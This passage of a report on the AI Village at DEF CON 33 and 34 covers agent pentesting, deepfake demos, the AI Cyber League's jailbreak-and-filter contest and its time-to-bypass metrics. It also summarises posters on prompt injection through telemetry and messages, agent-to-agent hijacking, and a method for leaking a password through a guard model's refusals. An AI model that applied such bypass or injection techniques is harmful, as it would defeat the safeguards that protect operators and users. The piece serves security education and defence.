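Lin's talk, which may not have been a village talk, addressed one of the choices on Ji and Yee's list, whether to use human or automated testers. His team had both look for weaknesses in a large university's live network. According to Bozdemir, the automated agents made their first successful attack in 18 minutes, compared with 45 for the humans, and cost $550 a day. The humans wrote clearer reports with less noise and noticed problems that depended on context.

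In one case, a human tester found that a public website let users save a link in their profile that would run code in a visitor's browser. The tester couldn't see the site's filter but guessed from experience how to get around it. The agent never examined the site closely enough to find the flaw, even when the researchers prompted it to. Bozdemir concludes that combining humans and agents is necessary. Bozdemir's company supplies human hackers, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

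These results are from mid-2025, and agents have improved greatly since. At the same convention, Keane Lucas of Anthropic reported that its model Claude had solved 15 of 30 challenges in one CTF but had failed to score in the qualifying round for DEF CON's own CTF. By April 2026, according to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), teams of agents in easier contests were competing for first place on speed alone. One winning team ran several models at once, with another model passing useful discoveries between them and prompting any that got stuck. Agents working alone still couldn't solve most challenges in the hardest contests then, though that may no longer be true.

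The failures had also changed. eSecurity Planet's *BSides 2026* describes a study in which models often identified the right weakness but failed because they sent a badly formed request or targeted the wrong machine. More attempts can fix many of these mistakes, but they cost money. Include Security observes that when teams are tied, the one that can afford more agents and better models tends to win. Automated red teams also benefit from a larger budget, so a report that a system survived such a test should include how much the testers spent.

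## Deepfake demonstrations, attack-and-defence contests and the programme of 2026

The AI Village also planned two hands-on activities for DEF CON 33. One was Deepfake Karaoke, a demonstration of software that gives people someone else's face or voice. The other was a purple-team exercise by the AI Cyber League, which runs contests in which students attack and defend chatbots. In 2026 the village kept deepfakes on its programme, left out the League and gave most of the remaining space to AI agents.

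### Deepfake Karaoke

AI Village advertised Deepfake Karaoke without describing it. A guide to the villages from the careers site SecurityCareers.help lists five deepfake systems with different computing needs and a "full purple team demonstration" from the League. The guide also lists GRT3, so it is evidence only of what the village intended.

The deepfake demonstrations probably went ahead. DarkOwl's *DefCon 33* (2025), an account by a company that sells data from the dark web, describes the village as one of the busiest at the convention, with waits of up to two hours to explore deepfakes and attend talks. It doesn't mention karaoke or the League, and no eyewitness account of the League's demonstration has turned up.

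The village's 2024 deepfake lab is the best guide to what visitors could do. In Axios' *Deepfakes are easy to make, but also easy to detect*, a reporter describes standing in front of a green screen while DeepFaceLive, a free program, replaced their face with Meghan Markle's in about ten seconds. Brandon Kovacs of the security company Bishop Fox, who worked on the lab with the village, could also change people's voices. The organisers asked the reporter to take off their glasses because the model couldn't easily cut around them.

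A detector then examined a ten-second recording of the result. The detector came from a research programme backed by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and scores videos from −5 to +5, where a positive score means the video is probably fake. The two checks gave 0.66 and 0.26, so the detector was correct by a small margin. A volunteer at the lab attributed the low scores partly to the detector not being connected to its cloud server. The checks also took a few minutes, which may be too long for an employee on a video call with someone who looks like the boss.

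Visitors in 2025 could presumably have used the five systems to compare what a scammer can do on an ordinary laptop and on an expensive graphics processor. That difference now matters less. At the 2026 convention, staff of Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, set up a live voice clone in about 15 minutes with open-source tools and ordinary hardware.

Reality Defender was also a sponsor in 2025. On 6 August, the day before the convention, its logo was the only one under "Sponsors" on the AI Village home page. The company sells deepfake detectors, and people who have just watched a stranger's face being swapped for a celebrity's are good prospects for it. There is no record of what, if anything, it demonstrated that year, but in 2026 it ran a game in the village called Guess the Deepfake.

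Dharva Khambholia, a researcher on the company's red team, reports that hundreds of security professionals played. Each judged 30 images and videos, knowing that half were fake, and the average score was below 15. Khambholia gives neither the exact average nor the number of players, so it is hard to tell how far below. Hundreds of people guessing at random would average very close to 15, so a score well below that would mean that the players had noticed real differences but drawn the wrong conclusions from them. This is possible, since some of the genuine pictures came from stock photography sites, and stock photographs can look artificial. The fakes may also have been better than an ordinary scammer's, since Reality Defender's own specialists made them.

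The company ran its detector on clips of visitors who had just tried the live face swap at the next station. According to Khambholia, the detector flagged every clip as manipulated, with at least 99.8 percent confidence. But all the clips were fake, so a program that labelled everything fake would also have flagged them all. The game's set of images and videos would have been a fairer test because half of it was genuine.

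Khambholia concludes that companies should build detection into their calls and other everyday systems. There is good reason not to rely on people's eyes, since newer generation methods leave fewer of the flickering edges and mismatched reflections that used to give fakes away. Companies can also change their procedures. In the best-known case, which Kovacs used to introduce his demonstrations, a finance employee sent $25 million to scammers after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Requiring staff to call the officer back on a known number before any large payment would probably have prevented this, even if nobody had spotted the fake.

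### The AI Cyber League's two measures

A detector also has to keep up as forgers change their methods. AI Village's 2026 post *AI Cyber League* describes all AI security this way. It argues that a truly secure model would have to be right every time, and that no such model will ever exist. A model that is right 99.999 percent of the time still fails once in 100,000 messages, or ten times a day on a service that handles a million messages a day, and persistent attackers succeed more often than that average.

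The post traces the problem to a 2004 trick called Bayesian poisoning. Some early spam filters added up the evidence from the words in a message, so a spammer could pad an advertisement with harmless words until it passed. That type of filter is permanently vulnerable to the trick, and the only fix is to switch to another type, which will have its own weaknesses.

Sven Cattell had already argued that security work should make each break difficult and short-lived. The League measures this in two ways. Time-to-bypass is how long attackers need to find a reliable way past the defences, and time-to-respond is how long defenders then take to react. The idea comes from the teams that fought spam on social media. The post quotes Pedram Keyani, a founding member of Facebook's site integrity team who now works at OpenAI, as saying that his team measured itself on how fast it could detect and respond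 to new attacks. According to the post, a jailbreak was at least part of the reason the US government banned Anthropic's model Fable, but jailbreaks are inevitable and Anthropic should likewise be judged on how fast and how well it patches them.

Noticing a bypass is the hardest part of responding to one. According to AI Village, mature teams spend most of their time on this, and mature companies spend far more on detection than on developing the model. Once they know about an attack, they can start with a crude fix such as a list of forbidden phrases, then retrain the model.

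An example with invented numbers shows how the two measures work together. If attackers need 30 days on average to find a bypass and defenders take 3 days to notice and close it, the attackers have a working bypass for 3 days in every 33, or about 9 percent of the time. Halving the defenders' response time reduces that to just under 5 percent. Doubling the time-to-bypass to 60 days has the same effect but is probably harder, since it depends on the attackers.

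But the two improvements differ in how well they prevent attacks. Without either one, attackers find about 11 bypasses a year. Doubling the time-to-bypass reduces this to about 6, while halving the response time raises it to nearly 12 because attackers start looking for the next bypass sooner.

A few more short-lived bypasses hardly matter for spam, but they matter a great deal if a single success could help someone make a biological weapon, since a patch the next day wouldn't undo the damage. AI Village agrees, writing that catastrophic abuse needs "a more expensive solution", but it doesn't describe one. It does suggest restricting a service to trusted people when there is little traffic, which could also work for dangerous abilities. Another option is to have a person approve any irreversible action. Fast response also doesn't help with models that people have downloaded, because the developer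 can't patch their copies.

The League's approach therefore suits services with heavy traffic, nearly all of it legitimate, where one failure does little harm. Most chatbots fit that description most of the time. The post bases its argument on the experience of people who have done this work and gives no measured times for any company. Such figures would be useful, and a company could report both without revealing how its filters work.

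### How the contest works

AICL's *About Us* describes the League as a purple-team competition for college students, run by a non-profit called AI League. The competition has three rounds over a semester so that teams can improve their defences between rounds.

The detailed rules come from the village's post about a small contest with Singapore Management University and HTX, a Singapore government agency. (Yap (2026) reports in *Inside DEF CON Singapore* that HTX and DEF CON's founder launched the convention's first Singapore edition that spring.) The League may have used different rules for its 2025 demonstration.

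All the teams in the Singapore contest defend the same chatbot. Each team builds a filter that receives the conversation so far and either blocks it or lets it through. Most conversations are ordinary ones from the organisers, and the rest are attacks from rival teams. The filter receives no label distinguishing the two. Teams do worse if they let attacks through or block ordinary conversations.

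An attacker's message must get the chatbot to break its rules while looking innocent enough to pass the other team's filter. A blatant jailbreak might work on the chatbot but be blocked by the filter. Attackers can't see the filter's code, so they learn about it by trying messages and watching what happens. The organisers keep the record of each conversation, so attackers can't rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies.

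The organisers give each team 5,000 ordinary conversations to start with. Each has about 12 steps, so the filter receives some 60,000 queries over two hours and has to make more than eight decisions a second. People can't review them all at that rate, and using a large language model for every decision might be slow or expensive.

False alarms are as much a problem here as for AI scorers looking for rare failures. In an invented example, a filter wrongly blocks 600 of 60,000 ordinary queries (1 percent) and catches 270 of 300 attacks.

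| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | 600 | 59,400 | 60,000 |
| Attacks | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Total | 870 | 59,430 | 60,300 |

The filter catches 90 percent of the attacks, but only 270 of its 870 blocks, or 31 percent, are correct. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per step, users would see at least one false alarm in about 11 percent of ordinary 12-step conversations, if the false alarms fall at random. The same arithmetic applies to a deepfake detector on a company's video calls, since nearly all the calls are genuine.

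The example also casts some doubt on the post's advice that the best model is often the most accurate. This filter makes the right decision about 99.0 percent of the time, but a filter that never blocked anything would be right 99.5 percent of the time while stopping no attacks. A team therefore has to decide how many annoyed customers it would accept to stop one more attack. To choose well, it would need an exact penalty for false alarms, which the post does not give.

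Amazon ran a comparable tournament in 2025 for AI systems that write software. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes attackers and defenders meeting in multi-turn conversations. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the organisers penalised overzealous blocking there too, and that each team received $250,000 in sponsorship and cloud computing credits. Amazon's defenders could train the coding model itself to be safer, whereas the League's teams change only the filter. The League's version is much cheaper to enter, and its results are easier to interpret because every team starts with the same chatbot.

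One weakness of the League's format as a test of its theory is that two hours is probably too short to collect new examples, retrain a model and check that it still lets ordinary users through. Defenders do have time to notice an attack and add a phrase to a blocklist. The three-round version for students gives better practice in responding to attacks, although the gap of several weeks between rounds is far longer than a real company could wait.

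Google and Airbus also held a contest, the GenSec CTF, at DEF CON 33, but *Accelerating adoption of AI for cybersecurity at DEF CON 33* (Bursztein and Tishchenko, 2025) doesn't place it in the AI Village.

### The turn to agents in 2026

AI Village's published programme for DEF CON 34 (6 to 9 August 2026) was far more detailed than its announcement for the year before, so some of the growth in the table below may come from better record-keeping.

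| | DEF CON 33 (2025) | DEF CON 34 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Deepfake Karaoke | Cyber Mirage and Guess the Deepfake |
| Contests and exercises | AI Cyber League demonstration; GRT3, later moved online | HalCTF and AI Village Plays Pokémon |
| Talks | At least three, probably more | 11 talks and a panel on DEF CON's stages; six fireside chats in the village |
| Posters | None announced | 34 |

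The deepfake demonstration changed least. In Cyber Mirage, Kovacs swapped faces and voices live. The demonstration was older than the table suggests, since Bishop Fox's *Brandon Kovacs to Speak at AI Village at DEFCON 32* lists one of the same name for 2024. Bishop Fox's *AI Village at DEF CON 34* (2026) adds that he would make the fakes with consumer recording gear and basic film technique, and show visitors where the technology still falls short.

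The main contest, HalCTF, was new. Participants built agents to do the hacking and were not allowed to touch the targets themselves. According to AI Village's *HalCTF*, each team of up to five packed its agent into a container (a file holding a program and everything it needs to run) and uploaded it. The agent then had a limited time to break into test systems and submit the flags it found. The first team to solve a challenge earned the most points, and some challenges lost value as more teams solved them.

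All the agents had to use language models through the village's central service, so a rich team could afford more practice beforehand but couldn't buy a stronger model for the contest.

The village called HalCTF a "first-of-its-kind" competition, which slightly overstates its novelty. DARPA had held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge at DEF CON 33, where autonomous AI systems worked to secure important software. That competition was mainly about defence, whereas HalCTF rewarded only attack. HalCTF's published rules don't include a defending team, so it measured how fast agents could find a way in but not the League's other measure, the time to respond.

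HalCTF also required more of its entrants than the Generative Red Teams had, because each team had to write and package a working agent. Beginners could instead try the Pokémon contest, in which people used open-source tools to help small local models play two old video games. There was also a session called "What is AI?" that needed no computer.

AI Village's *Events* describes the posters as a new track on attacks against agents. Twenty of the 34 titles contain "agent" or "agentic", and several others cover the same subject, such as one on detecting unauthorised tool calls. In 2025, only one of the village's three known talks, Robert Shala's on special tokens, had agents in its title.

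Many of the posters covered new routes for prompt injection. AI Village lists phone calls, Slack messages, product descriptions and telemetry, the records that computers send to a security team. If an agent reads those records to look for intruders, an intruder can try to leave instructions in them. Other posters covered attacks that spread from one agent to the next. A slow response is more harmful with these attacks, because each hijacked agent can hijack others before anybody notices.

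Larry Suto's poster "Block Means Yes" concerned a weakness in filters like those in the League's contest. Its title refers to extracting protected data through a guard model's refusals. Suppose a filter blocks any reply that would reveal a password. An attacker can ask whether the first letter is A, then B, and so on, until the filter blocks a question and so reveals the letter. Repeating this for each letter leaks the whole password, even though the filter makes every individual decision correctly. An eight-letter password in lower case has about 209 billion possibilities, but this method needs at most 208 questions.

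Rita Sabri's poster was about people who approve an agent's actions without really checking them, a problem for anyone who relies on human approval to prevent catastrophic mistakes. Jason Ross had given a similar warning at DEF CON 33. According to Bozdemir, he said the old advice to require approval for sensitive actions was already breaking down as companies put agents into automated workflows.

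The programme also addressed whether restricting AI with both defensive and offensive uses protects defenders or gives attackers the advantage. The village's co-chair, Emanuel Gawrieh, joined the security writer Bruce Schneier and staff from Anthropic and Google on the keynote panel about this question. Another speaker, Jeff Crume, compared Anthropic's Mythos model with SATAN, a free program from 1995 that administrators could use to find weaknesses in their own networks and intruders could use to find the same weaknesses first.
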